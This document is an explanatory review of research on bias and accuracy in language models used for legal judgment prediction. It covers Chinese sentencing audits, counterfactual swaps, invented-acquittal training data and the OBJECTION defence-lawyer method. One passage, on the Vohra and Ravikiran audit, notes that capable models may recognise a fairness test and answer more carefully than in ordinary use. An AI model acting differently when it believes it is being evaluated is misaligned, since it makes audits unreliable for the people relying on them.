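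Some swaps change the legal question. Indian law lets courts grant bail to women in certain serious cases where they would have to refuse it to men. India's statute on atrocities against Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes applies only to offenders from outside those groups. A model that gives the same answer after a change of gender or caste in such a case may be wrong about one of the two people, yet its consistency would count as fairness under the RFS. Training the model on a swapped copy of the case that keeps the original outcome would teach it to make the same error.

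Other swaps produce people who could not exist, so *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how language models prioritise emergency patients, excludes pregnancy and conditions such as prostate and ovarian complaints from its gender swaps. Its main test changes the patient's gender and first name together, and other tests change each separately. Replacing "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", another name common among Black women, shows how much predictions vary when neither race nor gender has changed. With a similar baseline, the Indian studies could have subtracted the effect of an unfamiliar name from the effect of religion or caste.

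Even a plausible copy tests less than full counterfactual fairness, because the other facts stay the same. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (2025), which deals with data about networks, describes searching the data instead for real examples with a different attribute but otherwise similar features. In law, this would mean matching a Muslim defendant's bail application with a similar one from a Hindu defendant. Both cases would be real, but they would have different facts and perhaps different judges, so religion might not be the only reason for a difference between the predictions.

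## Auditing language models as sentencing judges

The swap tests on Indian cases concerned yes-or-no questions, such as whether to grant bail. A prison term in months can reveal smaller shifts. *LLMs on Trial* changed one attribute at a time in 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and had 16 language models sentence the defendants as a judge would. Its dataset, JudiFair, covers 65 attributes. Of these, 25 describe the crime and the people involved, such as the defendant's gender, the victim's wealth or the season. The other 40 describe the proceedings, including the judge's religion, the level of the court and whether the public could attend.

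### Making the versions

The judgments come from an earlier dataset in which more than 40 legal experts marked the sentences that reveal facts such as the defendant's occupation. The JudiFair researchers make new versions of a case by replacing the marked sentence, for example changing "Defendant is male" to "Defendant is female" or "Defendant is non-binary", and keeping everything else the same. Chinese judgments don't normally mention some of the attributes, such as the prosecutor's sexual orientation, so the researchers add a sentence about them. They instruct the model to follow the new sentence if it conflicts with the facts.

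The 65 attributes have 161 possible values in total, and 161 × 1,100 gives the published total of 177,100 versions. That total seems to include cases that the researchers leave out of the analysis because the law makes some attributes relevant to some crimes. A defendant's occupation matters in a bribery case, for example, so they exclude crimes by officials when they vary occupation or education. When they vary the defendant's age, they exclude defendants under 18 or over 75, whom Chinese law treats more leniently. When they vary the victim's age, they exclude victims under 18 or over 60. Without these exclusions, the audit would count a correct application of the law as unfairness, as the consistency score for Indian statutes can.

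Some of the remaining attributes may still provide information about the case. The researchers note that higher courts usually handle more serious cases, so a model that gives a longer sentence in a high court may be using the court as a proxy for facts that the text leaves out. The prompt says that any sentencing factor it doesn't mention does not exist, so a model that followed its instructions would ignore the level of the court. But relying on the level of the court is a different kind of fault from relying on ethnicity, and the audit counts both as bias.

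### Three measures

Inconsistency is the share of judgments in which the model's output changes when the attribute changes. The researchers calculate this share, pₗ, for each attribute l and average the results, with weights wₗ equal to the number of usable cases:

Inconsistency = Σ wₗpₗ / Σ wₗ.

This counts every change, including changes that cancel out. To find bias, which has a consistent direction, they fit a regression for each attribute:

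ln(S + 1) = γ + Σⱼ αⱼ Treatedⱼ + Σᵢ βᵢ IDᵢ + ε.

S is the sentence in months. Treatedⱼ is 1 if the version has value j of the attribute, such as "female", and 0 otherwise. IDᵢ is 1 for all versions of judgment i, so its coefficient βᵢ, called a fixed effect, absorbs everything those versions share, including how serious the crime was. αⱼ therefore measures differences only between versions of the same judgment. If αⱼ is 0.05, the model gives sentences about 5% longer when the attribute has value j than when it has the reference value, such as "male". Taking the logarithm of S keeps a few very long sentences from dominating the result.

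Setting aside one reference value per attribute leaves 96 comparisons for each model. At a significance threshold of 10%, an unbiased model would still produce about 9.6 significant results by chance. The researchers therefore calculate the probability of getting at least k of them:

p = Σ C(96, l) × 0.1ˡ × 0.9⁹⁶⁻ˡ, summed from l = k to 96,

where C(96, l) is the number of ways to choose l comparisons out of 96. By this formula, 12 or more significant results would occur by chance 25% of the time, and 16 or more about 3% of the time. Qwen2.5 72B, a Chinese model, had 37.

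The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, but the results for Muslim, Buddhist and Christian defendants all depend on the same versions with an atheist defendant. Large counts will therefore occur by chance somewhat more often than the formula implies, though this is unlikely to explain a count of 37.

To measure imbalanced inaccuracy, the researchers run the same regression on the absolute difference between the predicted and real sentences. As with macro-F1 scores, a model can be equally inaccurate for men and women and still treat them differently.

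### What the audit found

The researchers tested 15 models at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word, and 13 at temperature 1, which makes the choice more random. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Inconsistency, temperature 0 / 1 | Biased attributes out of 65, temperature 0 / 1 | Mean error in months, temperature 0 / 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 | 17% / 77% | 39 / 12 | 48.0 / 51.0 |
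| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 13% / 28% | 30 / 20 | 56.1 / 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 14% / 60% | 30 / 12 | 61.8 / 59.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 55% / 74% | 22 / 13 | 46.3 / 48.9 |
| LFM 40B | 59% / 79% | 12 / 13 | 111.1 / 96.9 |

The paper's text reports an average inconsistency of over 15% at temperature 0. The published scores of the 15 models average 21%, or 15% without DeepSeek R1 and LFM 40B.

It is hard to say how much of this inconsistency comes from the attributes. It rises steeply with temperature on the same cases, so much of it at temperature 1 must be random. Language models can also answer the same prompt differently at temperature 0. Running each version of a case twice would show how often the sentence changes when the prompt stays the same, but the inconsistency score doesn't subtract this baseline. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical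 audit, points out that researchers rarely make this comparison.

The evidence of bias is stronger, because random changes have no consistent direction. At temperature 0, 14 of the 15 models, all but LFM 40B, had more significant results than chance would explain. Demographic attributes produced significantly more bias than other attributes. The most frequent sources of bias included the defendant's wealth and two procedural attributes, the level of the court and whether the defendant was under restrictions such as detention before trial. The researchers also report slightly more bias from procedural attributes than from those describing the crime and the people involved. On average, 40% of the procedural attributes had a significant effect, compared with 39% of the others.

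Many of the effects were small. GLM 4, another Chinese model, gave defendants with no savings sentences about 5% shorter than those it gave defendants with a million yuan. Its sentences were about 7% longer when the judge had no savings, and about 7% longer in a high court than in a primary court. On a five-year sentence, 7% is about four months. A 1% effect for defendants from outside the area was also statistically significant, and it counts as one biased attribute, the same as a 7% effect.

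The gender coefficients published in *LLMs on Trial* differ in direction between models, even those from the same developer. GLM 4 and Qwen2.5 72B gave women sentences 3% and 4% shorter than men's, but GLM 4 Flash gave women sentences 6% longer, and Qwen2.5 7B and Gemini Flash 1.5 gave them sentences 11% longer. These results don't support the paper's claim that the models' biases tend to mirror those of human courts, which often treat women more leniently.

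All the models predicted sentences poorly. The mean absolute error was 65 months, and the mean percentage error was 219% of the real sentence. A prediction that is too short can't be wrong by more than 100%, so the models must often have predicted sentences that were far too long. However, a few very short real sentences can inflate this average. The prompt may also have contributed, since its only sample answer is 180 months for intentional homicide.

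This harshness makes the third measure, imbalanced inaccuracy, less informative. All versions of a case have the same real sentence. If that sentence is 30 months and a model predicts 60 for a man and 66 for a woman, the errors are 30 and 36 months, which differ by 6 months, just as the predictions do. When predictions are too long, imbalanced inaccuracy therefore largely repeats the measure of bias. The researchers counted significant imbalanced inaccuracy in 14 of the 15 models, and models with more biased attributes tended to have more of it.

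A model's size, release date and country of origin made no significant difference to its fairness, but with only 15 models, the audit could have detected only strong relationships. The models were released between January 2024 and January 2025, and nearly all were small or medium-sized models that don't reason at length before answering, so the results are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

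### Are more accurate models more biased?

The researchers found that models with smaller errors showed bias on more attributes (p = 0.004). They suggest that models become more accurate by learning the patterns of real courts, which generally makes them less fair. If so, debiasing would probably reduce accuracy.

The correlation depends heavily on one model. It is −0.70 across all 15 models, calculated from the published figures. Without LFM 40B, which had by far the largest error and the fewest biased attributes, it weakens to −0.42 and is no longer significant (p = 0.14).

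An erratic model would also seem less biased because noise makes bias harder to detect. Suppose two models both give women sentences 5% longer on average, and each sentences 1,000 men and their female copies. On the logarithmic scale, the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.3 for the steadier model and 1.0 for the erratic one. Dividing by √1,000 gives standard errors of about 0.0095 and 0.032. The same bias is then more than five standard errors from zero for the steadier model but only 1.6 for the erratic one, which is not significant even at the 10% level.

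The results at different temperatures support this explanation. When the researchers raised the temperature of Gemini Flash 1.5 from 0 to 1, its mean error stayed at 56.1 months, but the number of biased attributes fell from 30 to 20. Phi 4's count fell from 39 to 12, while its error rose by only three months. Randomness probably hid the models' biases, as the researchers suggest, rather than making the models much fairer. DeepSeek R1 fits the same pattern. It was the most accurate model at temperature 0, but it was also very inconsistent and had fewer biased attributes than average. Comparing the average size of the effects would be a better test than counting how many reach significance.

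Label bias could produce a real link between accuracy and bias, because a model that reproduces the courts' prejudices will match their recorded sentences more closely. But label bias can't explain biases about facts that Chinese judgments don't normally record, such as sexual orientation. If the real sentences were decided without that information in the record, a model gains no accuracy by treating gay defendants differently.

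Even a solid correlation between models would not show what happens when a developer debiases one of them. If a model adds 5% to a 60-month sentence because of the defendant's religion, removing that effect changes the prediction by about three months. If the correction changes nothing else, the error can grow by at most about three months, which is small compared with the average error of 65 months.

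### Running the audit on other models

*JustEva* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) turns the audit into a toolkit that requires no programming. Users enter the details of an online model, and the software sends it the JudiFair cases, runs the regressions and the test for chance results, and displays the three measures. Users can also upload predictions from a model on their own computers or add new attributes. The toolkit is open source, but it relies on Stata, a commercial statistics program.

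JustEva's trial run covers GLM 4, Qwen2.5 72B and Gemini Flash 1.5 and gives the same figures as *LLMs on Trial*, so it adds no new evidence about language models. JustEva would be most useful for testing one model before and after debiasing, but the results screen that Xue and colleagues describe does not include the model's overall error. A developer would have to calculate any loss of accuracy separately.

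### Predicting the charge instead of the sentence

*JUDICIOUS*, a benchmark that Dai and Lin presented to the Cognitive Science Society in 2025, tests whether irrelevant details change the charge a language model predicts. For each of 11 charges, they collected five real Chinese cases and had language models write 45 similar ones. They then added information about the defendant's gender, sexual orientation, age, wealth or appearance to these 550 cases, producing 7,150 altered versions. They tested six older models only on charges because most of the models were poor at predicting prison terms.

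The share of correct charges usually changed by less than four percentage points, and Dai and Lin conclude that most of the models are robust. However, overall accuracy doesn't measure whether answers to individual cases are stable. They also used Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, to measure whether each altered case got the same type of answer as its original (the right charge, a lighter one, a more serious one or something else). HanFei, a Chinese legal model, scored between 0.81 and 0.95. A Chinese version of Llama 2 scored only 0.16 to 0.27, although its accuracy changed by at most four points, because its errors moved to different cases without becoming much more or less frequent.

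For ChatGLM3, kappa was 0.83 when the added text described a poor defendant, 0.83 for one of average means and 0.84 for a rich one. Adding a sentence about wealth therefore seems to have changed the model's judgments more than the level of wealth it described.

When the text described the defendant as very attractive, the accuracy of the legal model Lawyer-LLaMA fell by 57 points and its leniency score rose to 0.96 out of 1. The score also counts missing answers and nonexistent charges as lenient, so the results may reflect either a bias towards attractive defendants or a failure to give usable answers.

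### Newer models and other countries

The 2026 survey *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* describes JudiFair as the first large-scale benchmark of judicial fairness for language models, but notes that it covers only Chinese law. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) ran a broader but shallower audit in English, with 11 newer models and ten kinds of decision, including criminal sentencing. In one example, a first-time offender has two grams of marijuana, and the model chooses between a diversion programme, probation and prison. The researchers changed his name from James Smith to Jamal Washington and checked whether the decision changed.

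Basu and Chakraborty found that demographic swaps changed 3.7% of criminal justice decisions, or about four out of 110. Unlike the JudiFair researchers, they also measured a baseline by changing only punctuation or replacing one word with a synonym. Those edits changed about 5% of decisions, so the demographic swaps had no detectable effect. But the baseline probably varies between models. GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 changed none of their decisions in the demographic tests across all ten areas, which would be unlikely if 5% of their answers changed at random.

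The rate was higher in cases based on real defendants. Basu and Chakraborty built 200 pairs of cases from records of COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Changing the name and race altered 7.5% of GPT-5.2's decisions, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 12.0%. That range includes the 5% baseline, and the rate does not show whether the changes favoured one race. In a smaller test of 50 pairs, rewording the case to emphasise rehabilitation rather than reoffending altered 16% of decisions.

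The researchers also tried a remedy in which the model only extracts facts, such as the charge, the prior record and the strength of the evidence, and a short program with fixed rules makes the decision. Across the ten areas, this reduced the share of changed decisions for seven of nine models, in one case from 5.5% to zero. For GPT-5.2, the share rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because the model extracted facts inconsistently. The researchers report how consistent the decisions were but not whether they were correct, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

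Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) show in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* how much such results can depend on the audit's design. They tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. To check that the audit could detect bias, they planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings. The audit measured a large gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably detect the smallest gaps.

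When four applications differed only in the names, the models ranked them equally and nearly always identified the request as a test of fairness. JudiFair makes the comparison less obvious by showing a model only one version at a time. But a case file that mentions the judge's lack of savings is unusual, so a capable model might still recognise the test and answer more carefully than it would in ordinary use.

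*Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026) tests models for gender bias outside criminal law by asking them to divide parenting time in a Czech divorce and varying the facts.

### Comparisons with human judges

An audit has to compare models with human judges to show whether using them would make a court less fair. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The precedent supported the conviction in some versions and reversal in others. The defendant was either a remorseful Croat who had worked for reconciliation or a Serb who had mocked the tribunal, a difference with no bearing on the legal question. The judges tended to favour the sympathetic defendant and gave the precedent little weight. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, as law students in the same experiment had mostly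 done.

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models, including ChatGPT 5 and DeepSeek V3.1, on court scenarios adapted from psychological research. The models were modestly fairer than people overall, but they had a stronger tendency than people to see victims as especially virtuous. Their answers varied between runs, and some models occasionally refused to answer.

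In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated their comparison using GPT-5 and a more ordinary case. A woman suffered $750,000 worth of pain and other non-economic harm in a car accident. Kansas law limits such damages to $250,000 and Nebraska law does not, and the judge has to decide which state's law applies. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time. Neither the model nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party. But the judges applied the Kansas limit in 31% of their decisions, although the law called for it in 46%, perhaps because they thought the limit unjust.

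The 200 runs are 25 repetitions of eight versions of one case, so they show that GPT-5 is consistent but not that it would be right in 200 different disputes. The question also has only two possible answers, one of them correct by design, whereas a prison sentence can fall anywhere in a wide range, so an irrelevant fact could add a few months. GPT-5's perfect score therefore doesn't contradict the small biases that JudiFair found in older models.

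Posner and Saran add that some of the judges' departures from the expected answer may have been legitimate. In half the versions, the legal test is which state has the "most significant relationship" to the case, which leaves room for discretion. GPT-5's accuracy depends heavily on which answers count as correct. Scored against the judges' actual rulings, as most legal prediction systems are, it would be only 52% accurate, while a model that always chose Nebraska, regardless of the law, would be 69% accurate.

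## Training on invented acquittals

The sentencing audits start from a conviction, so they cannot show whether a model would convict an innocent person. This is hard to study with Chinese judgments because courts in China almost never acquit. Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, cite official statistics and earlier studies that put the acquittal rate in public prosecutions below 0.1% since 2010. Acquittals are this rare because prosecutors review each case before trial and drop those with too little evidence.

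Standard datasets such as CAIL2018 contain only convictions, so a model trained on them learns to choose a charge but not when to acquit. In *Beyond Guilt*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested DISC-LawLLM, a Chinese legal language model, on a mix of guilty and innocent cases. It judged 61.07% of the guilty cases correctly and 0% of the innocent ones. Its errors on guilty cases were probably wrong charges, because a model that always convicts would get every guilty verdict right.

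To teach models to acquit, Zhang and colleagues created LJPIV (Legal Judgment Prediction with Innocent Verdicts), a dataset in which a language model turned real convictions into invented acquittals. Later papers also use the name LJPIV for the models trained on this dataset.

### Three steps to a conviction

The dataset follows a three-step structure of criminal liability that is common in civil law countries such as Germany, Japan and South Korea:

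- **Offence:** does the conduct meet every element of the crime, such as the act, the harm and the intent?
- **Unlawfulness:** did the person have a justification, such as self-defence?
- **Culpability:** can the law hold the person responsible, given their age and mental state, for example?

A court convicts only if the case passes all three steps. Suppose Hu, the CAIL2018 defendant convicted of intentional injury, hit someone with a bottle. The case would fail at the first step if the blow didn't injure the victim seriously enough for the charge. It would fail at the second if Hu was fending off a knife attack, and at the third if Hu was a young child.

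Zhang and colleagues prompted a language model to rewrite the facts of a conviction so that the case would fail at a chosen step. In one example for the first step, the defendant had felled enough timber for it to be a crime. The rewritten version reduces the volume to below the criminal threshold, so the felling is no longer an offence. The invented acquittals fail at the three steps in a ratio of 3:1:1.

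Unlike an identity swap, this kind of counterfactual edit should change the prediction.

Five annotators checked the rewritten cases. People who read cases one at a time can catch a change that would not lead to an acquittal, but they may miss a pattern across hundreds of cases. If the language model often introduces a justification with the same kind of phrase, the phrase will reveal the answer even if each case is legally sound.

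### Results on the invented cases

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2, a general-purpose Chinese language model, in two ways. Direct fine-tuning trained it to give the final answer straight from the facts, while three-step fine-tuning trained it to work through offence, unlawfulness and culpability first. Qwen2's accuracy was 29.82% with a plain prompt before fine-tuning, 82.68% after direct fine-tuning and 86.96% after three-step fine-tuning.

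The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 280 guilty and 280 innocent cases. A model that always answered "innocent" would score 50% on such a set, so the untrained model did much worse than that. Most of the improvement came simply from training on acquittals. The three steps added about four points, or 24 cases.

Accuracy fell to 68.00% and 56.25% on two other Chinese datasets that Zhang and colleagues had extended with invented acquittals. If half the cases in these datasets are also acquittals, 56.25% is only about six points better than always answering "innocent".

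The trained models were also less accurate on guilty cases than on innocent ones. This is partly because the model has to choose the right charge from many in a guilty case, while every innocent case has the same answer. But the same imbalance appeared in a later test that scored only the verdict.

### Real acquittals from South Korea

*OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) tested whether training on invented acquittals helps with real ones. The paper compares its own method, which adds a defence lawyer at prediction time, with other methods, including LJPIV.

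They collected 3,412 criminal judgments from South Korean trial courts, 2,121 acquittals and 1,291 convictions. They searched for the acquittals using keywords such as "self-defense" and a stock phrase meaning "lack of proof of crime", and a police investigator checked which legal step each one belonged to. The charge failed at the offence step in 69% of the acquittals, at unlawfulness in 20% and at culpability in 11%, fairly close to the mix in LJPIV.

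The public release, *Natural Innocent*, is a revised set of 3,200 cases in Korean. It has 98 acquittals for lack of culpability, compared with 226 in the paper, so the labels for the three steps may not be very reliable. The overall split between convictions and acquittals changed little.

Jeong and Lee retrained LJPIV using Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the same family as Qwen2. The table compares their version with Qwen2.5-7B without fine-tuning, which was prompted to list the person, act, target and mental state, then go through the three steps. Accuracy is calculated from the published error rates.

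| Test cases | Model | FGR | FNR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL2018 with invented acquittals | Untrained | 53.21% | 3.93% | 71% |
| | LJPIV | 9.29% | 27.14% | 82% |
| ELAM (Chinese) with invented acquittals | Untrained | 56.40% | 5.60% | 69% |
| | LJPIV | 47.60% | 2.40% | 75% |
| Korean judgments with real acquittals | Untrained | 84.49% | 9.99% | 44% |
| | LJPIV | 82.93% | 50.12% | 29% |

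On CAIL2018, the kind of data it was trained on, LJPIV had a false guilty rate 44 percentage points lower than the untrained model's and a false not-guilty rate 23 points higher. Overall accuracy still rose, but only because half the test cases had innocent defendants. In 1,000 Chinese prosecutions with a single acquittal, the untrained model would wrongly acquit about 39 defendants and LJPIV about 271. Accuracy against the courts' actual verdicts would fall from about 96% to 73%.

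On the Korean judgments, LJPIV did worse than chance, with only about 30% of its verdicts correct. It classified 82.93% of the innocent defendants as guilty, but only about half of the guilty ones.

The untrained model's result shows that guilty bias can arise without fine-tuning on legal data. The bias also appears when the text includes the reason for the acquittal. The untrained model convicted in 86% of the cases where the court had accepted a justification such as self-defence, about the same share as at the offence step. The bias is common across models but not universal. With the same prompt, GPT-4.1 mini convicted 60% of the innocent Korean defendants, Gemini 2.5 Flash 77% and Gemma 2 9B 90%. Llama 3.1 8B convicted only 37%, but it also acquitted 45% of the guilty ones.

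### Artificial cues or a different country

Jeong and Lee blame LJPIV's failure on artificial cues in the invented acquittals. In their example, a man chokes his wife during a quarrel. The rewritten version says he did it to stop her from jumping off the building, but he keeps choking her until she no longer reacts, then locks the door and leaves. The stated purpose is conspicuous and does not fit the rest of the story. In their real example, a passenger punches the driver, the driver grapples with him, and both fall. The passenger hits his head and later dies. The text never says the driver acted lawfully, so the reader has to infer it from the sequence of events.

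A model trained on invented acquittals could learn to acquit if and only if a text contains a convenient excuse. It would then do well on invented acquittals but badly on real ones.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, found this kind of behaviour using only Chinese law. Their paper is mainly about editing a model to correct wrongful guilty verdicts while keeping sound ones, but they also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B directly on real convictions paired with invented copies in which the charge fails. The fine-tuned model's macro-F1 on new pairs was 98.87 out of 100. They then gave it 1,150 texts containing only the statement that the defendant was accused of a certain crime, and it predicted that the charge was established in every one. Two law students had independently reviewed each invented case before training, but this did not prevent the problem.

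Wang and colleagues also retrained LJPIV's three-step method on their pairs. With Qwen3-8B as the base model, its average output leaned towards "not established" even when the text contained all the necessary evidence. With GLM-4-9B, it leaned towards "established" even for a bare accusation. The method therefore does not reliably train a model to respond to the evidence.

The Korean test is weaker evidence for artificial cues because it changes several things at once. LJPIV was trained on Chinese cases, and the Korean cases differ in language, legal system and drafting style. Jeong and Lee also selected the acquittals by keyword and added the convictions for comparison, so the two groups may differ in ways unrelated to guilt. A model trained only on real Chinese acquittals might also have failed on the Korean cases.

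Artificial cues are also a poor explanation for the high FGR itself, because the untrained model's FGR was slightly higher. After training on invented acquittals, LJPIV predicted guilty verdicts for 33 fewer of the 2,121 real innocent defendants than the untrained model did, a difference of less than two percentage points.

The main difference is in the guilty cases, where the FNR was 50.12% for LJPIV and 9.99% for the untrained model. This could be because Korean convictions contain wording similar to the cues of innocence, or because LJPIV lost some ability in Korean after fine-tuning on Chinese. Its FNR on ELAM was only 2.40%, so the training does not make it miss convictions everywhere. Testing it on Korean convictions translated into Chinese would help to separate the two explanations.

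The ELAM results are more informative about the invented acquittals because the language, the country and the method of rewriting stay the same. LJPIV's FGR on ELAM was 47.60%, about five times its rate on CAIL2018 and only nine points below the untrained model's. Much of what it learned about innocence therefore did not carry over, even to other invented cases. This suggests that it relied on features specific to the CAIL2018 cases rather than on a general sign that a language model had rewritten the text.

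The invented and real acquittals also differ legally. In LJPIV, the text contains a fact that clears the defendant, such as the smaller volume of timber. Many of the Korean courts acquitted because the prosecution had not proved its case, which need not involve any such fact. A model trained on the invented acquittals has not learned to acquit for lack of proof.

### Chinese cases that never reached trial

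Prosecutors' decisions provide real examples from China, in Chinese. Lu and colleagues collected 4,630 of them, covering 190 charges. They include cases that went to trial and three kinds that prosecutors dropped: cases with insufficient evidence, cases where the person had committed no crime or was not liable, and cases where the person was guilty but did not need punishment. The last kind is not an acquittal, and all three record a prosecutor's view instead of a court's.

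Lu and colleagues tested LawLLM-7B, a model from the DISC-LawLLM project, and the general-purpose model it was built on. They did not test LJPIV. The table gives F1 for each kind of dropped case.

| Model | Insufficient evidence | No crime or no liability | Guilty, no punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (general-purpose) | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| LawLLM-7B (legal version) | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
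| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Legal training made the small model worse at recognising all three. Its F1 for cases that went to trial also fell, from 0.87 to 0.64, so the model was not simply predicting prosecution more often. The larger general-purpose models did much better, especially at identifying insufficient evidence.

Training on real examples does not automatically solve the problem either. Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on 2,000 real decisions, rewarding it for the right label in the right format. When 55% of the training cases had insufficient evidence, the model found 91% of such cases in the test set, up from 24% before training. But it had learned to give that answer more often without learning to recognise when the evidence was insufficient. Its precision fell from 64% to 8%, so more than nine in ten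 of its "insufficient evidence" predictions were wrong.

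## Adding a defence lawyer at prediction time

Models trained on acquittals did not reliably learn when to acquit. Jeong and Lee therefore leave the model's weights unchanged and instead change how it is prompted on each new case. In their system, OBJECTION, a language model judges the case, gets a second prompt to argue for the defence, and then judges again. They reason that the facts section usually follows the prosecution's account, so the model needs the defence's side in every case.

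### How OBJECTION reaches a verdict

The same model plays judge and lawyer. It starts by extracting four elements from the text:

- **Subject:** who acted.
- **Object:** the victim or target.
- **Act:** the physical conduct and its consequences.
- **Mental state:** signs of what the person intended or knew.

The model quotes a supporting passage for each element and leaves the entry blank if the text has none. In one real case, a man who had lost money at cards came back with a knife and stabbed the defendant, causing shallow cuts. After someone took the knife away, the defendant pinned the man down with a knee on his neck for about ten minutes and called the police twice, and the man died. The pinning and the death go under "act". The calls to the police go under "mental state" because they suggest that the defendant wanted to restrain the man, not kill him.

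The model then takes the three legal steps used in LJPIV: offence, unlawfulness and culpability. At each step k it produces three texts:

jₖ = M(X), dₖ = A(jₖ, X), yₖ = M(jₖ, dₖ, X).

X is the case, M is the model prompted as a judge and A is the same model prompted as a lawyer. The first judgement is jₖ, the defence argument is dₖ and the final judgement is yₖ.

The lawyer is prompted to raise any reasonable doubt that belongs to the current step and support it with quotations from the facts, or to answer "No Objection" if there is none. The last prompt presents the model's own first judgement as the prosecution's view and instructs the model to accept only defence points consistent with the facts.

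In the knife case, the model first classified ten minutes of pressure on the man's neck as excessive, on the grounds that the danger had ended once he lost his knife. The lawyer pointed out that the man was still struggling and threatening to kill the defendant, who held him only until the police came. The model then classified the act as self-defence.

The lawyer could dispute the conclusion here because both sides agreed on the events. The lawyer can dispute less when the facts section states a disputed allegation as fact. The defendant's denial then contradicts that section, and the last prompt instructs the model to ignore the denial.

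As soon as a final judgement favours the defendant, OBJECTION acquits and skips the remaining steps. This saves time, but it also means that the defence has to win only one of the three steps to secure an acquittal. With Qwen 2.5 7B, OBJECTION averaged 7.2 model calls and 6.8 seconds per case. Without a lawyer, the same extraction and three steps took four calls and 3.4 seconds.

### The trade-off with Qwen 2.5

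Jeong and Lee tested OBJECTION on the CAIL2018 and ELAM cases with invented acquittals. The baseline in the table extracts the four elements and takes the three steps, but judges each step only once. Accuracy is calculated from the error rates, given that Zhang and colleagues built both datasets with equal numbers of guilty and innocent cases.

| Qwen 2.5 7B | CAIL: FGR | CAIL: FNR | CAIL: accuracy | ELAM: FGR | ELAM: FNR | ELAM: accuracy |
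|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 53.21% | 3.93% | 71.4% | 56.40% | 5.60% | 69.0% |
| OBJECTION | 10.71% | 33.93% | 77.7% | 23.20% | 21.60% | 77.6% |
| OBJECTION without the lawyer | 27.86% | 37.14% | 67.5% | 38.80% | 2.00% | 79.6% |
| Neutral critic instead of the lawyer | 55.71% | 5.71% | 69.3% | 56.40% | 2.00% | 70.8% |
| OBJECTION without extraction | 13.21% | 42.14% | 72.3% | 8.00% | 62.40% | 64.8% |
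| OBJECTION without the three steps | 31.07% | 72.14% | 48.4% | 34.80% | 68.00% | 48.6% |

On the CAIL cases, OBJECTION convicted 30 of 280 innocent defendants, compared with 149 for the baseline, which lowered the false guilty rate by 42.5 percentage points. But it also acquitted 95 of 280 guilty defendants, compared with 11 for the baseline, which raised the false not-guilty rate by 30 points. Macro-F1 rose from 0.70 to 0.78. Wang and colleagues later tested OBJECTION with Qwen3-8B on matched pairs and found a similar imbalance, with a false guilty rate of 10.09% and a false not-guilty rate of 38.70%.

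### How the mix of cases changes the accuracy cost

If π is the share of defendants who are guilty, then

accuracy = 1 − π × FNR − (1 − π) × FGR.

Unlike the two error rates, which measure the model, π is a property of the courtroom. The next table applies the CAIL error rates to 1,000 defendants. Each cell gives the number for the baseline first, then the number for OBJECTION.

| Share who are guilty | Accuracy | Wrongful convictions | Wrongful acquittals |
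|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71%, 78% | 266, 54 | 20, 170 |
| 95% | 94%, 67% | 27, 5 | 37, 322 |
| 99.9% | 96%, 66% | 0.5, 0.1 | 39, 339 |

OBJECTION is more accurate than the baseline only if fewer than about 59% of the defendants are guilty. This threshold is the fall in FGR divided by the sum of the fall in FGR and the rise in FNR, or 42.5 / (42.5 + 30). When 95% of defendants are guilty, OBJECTION also lowers macro-F1, from 0.69 to 0.50, because wrongful acquittals far outnumber correct ones.

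Jeong and Lee reply that the imbalance is deliberate. They argue that a false conviction is irreversible, while a false acquittal can be corrected. Whether an acquittal can be corrected depends on the country. South Korean prosecutors can appeal against an acquittal, but in the United States it is normally final.

The OBJECTION paper opens with the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this allows up to ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction prevented. When half the defendants are guilty, OBJECTION adds about 0.7 wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction it prevents, which is well within the limit. When 95% are guilty, it adds about 13, which is slightly too many. When 99.9% are guilty, roughly the conviction rate in Chinese public prosecutions, it adds about 700, which few people who accept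 the maxim would accept.

They also say that FGR fell by substantially more than FNR rose across their settings. This was true for Qwen 2.5, but for Llama 3.1 on ELAM, FGR fell by 22.4 points and FNR rose by 21.6. A larger change in a rate can also affect fewer people if the rate applies to a smaller group.

### What the lawyer contributes

On ELAM, a balanced test, removing the lawyer raised FGR from 23.20% to 38.80% but cut FNR from 21.60% to 2.00%, so accuracy was two points lower with the lawyer than without it. Jeong and Lee accept that the lawyer acts as a counterweight and does not improve the model's reasoning. In their view, it makes the verdicts fairer by making the model more likely to acquit.

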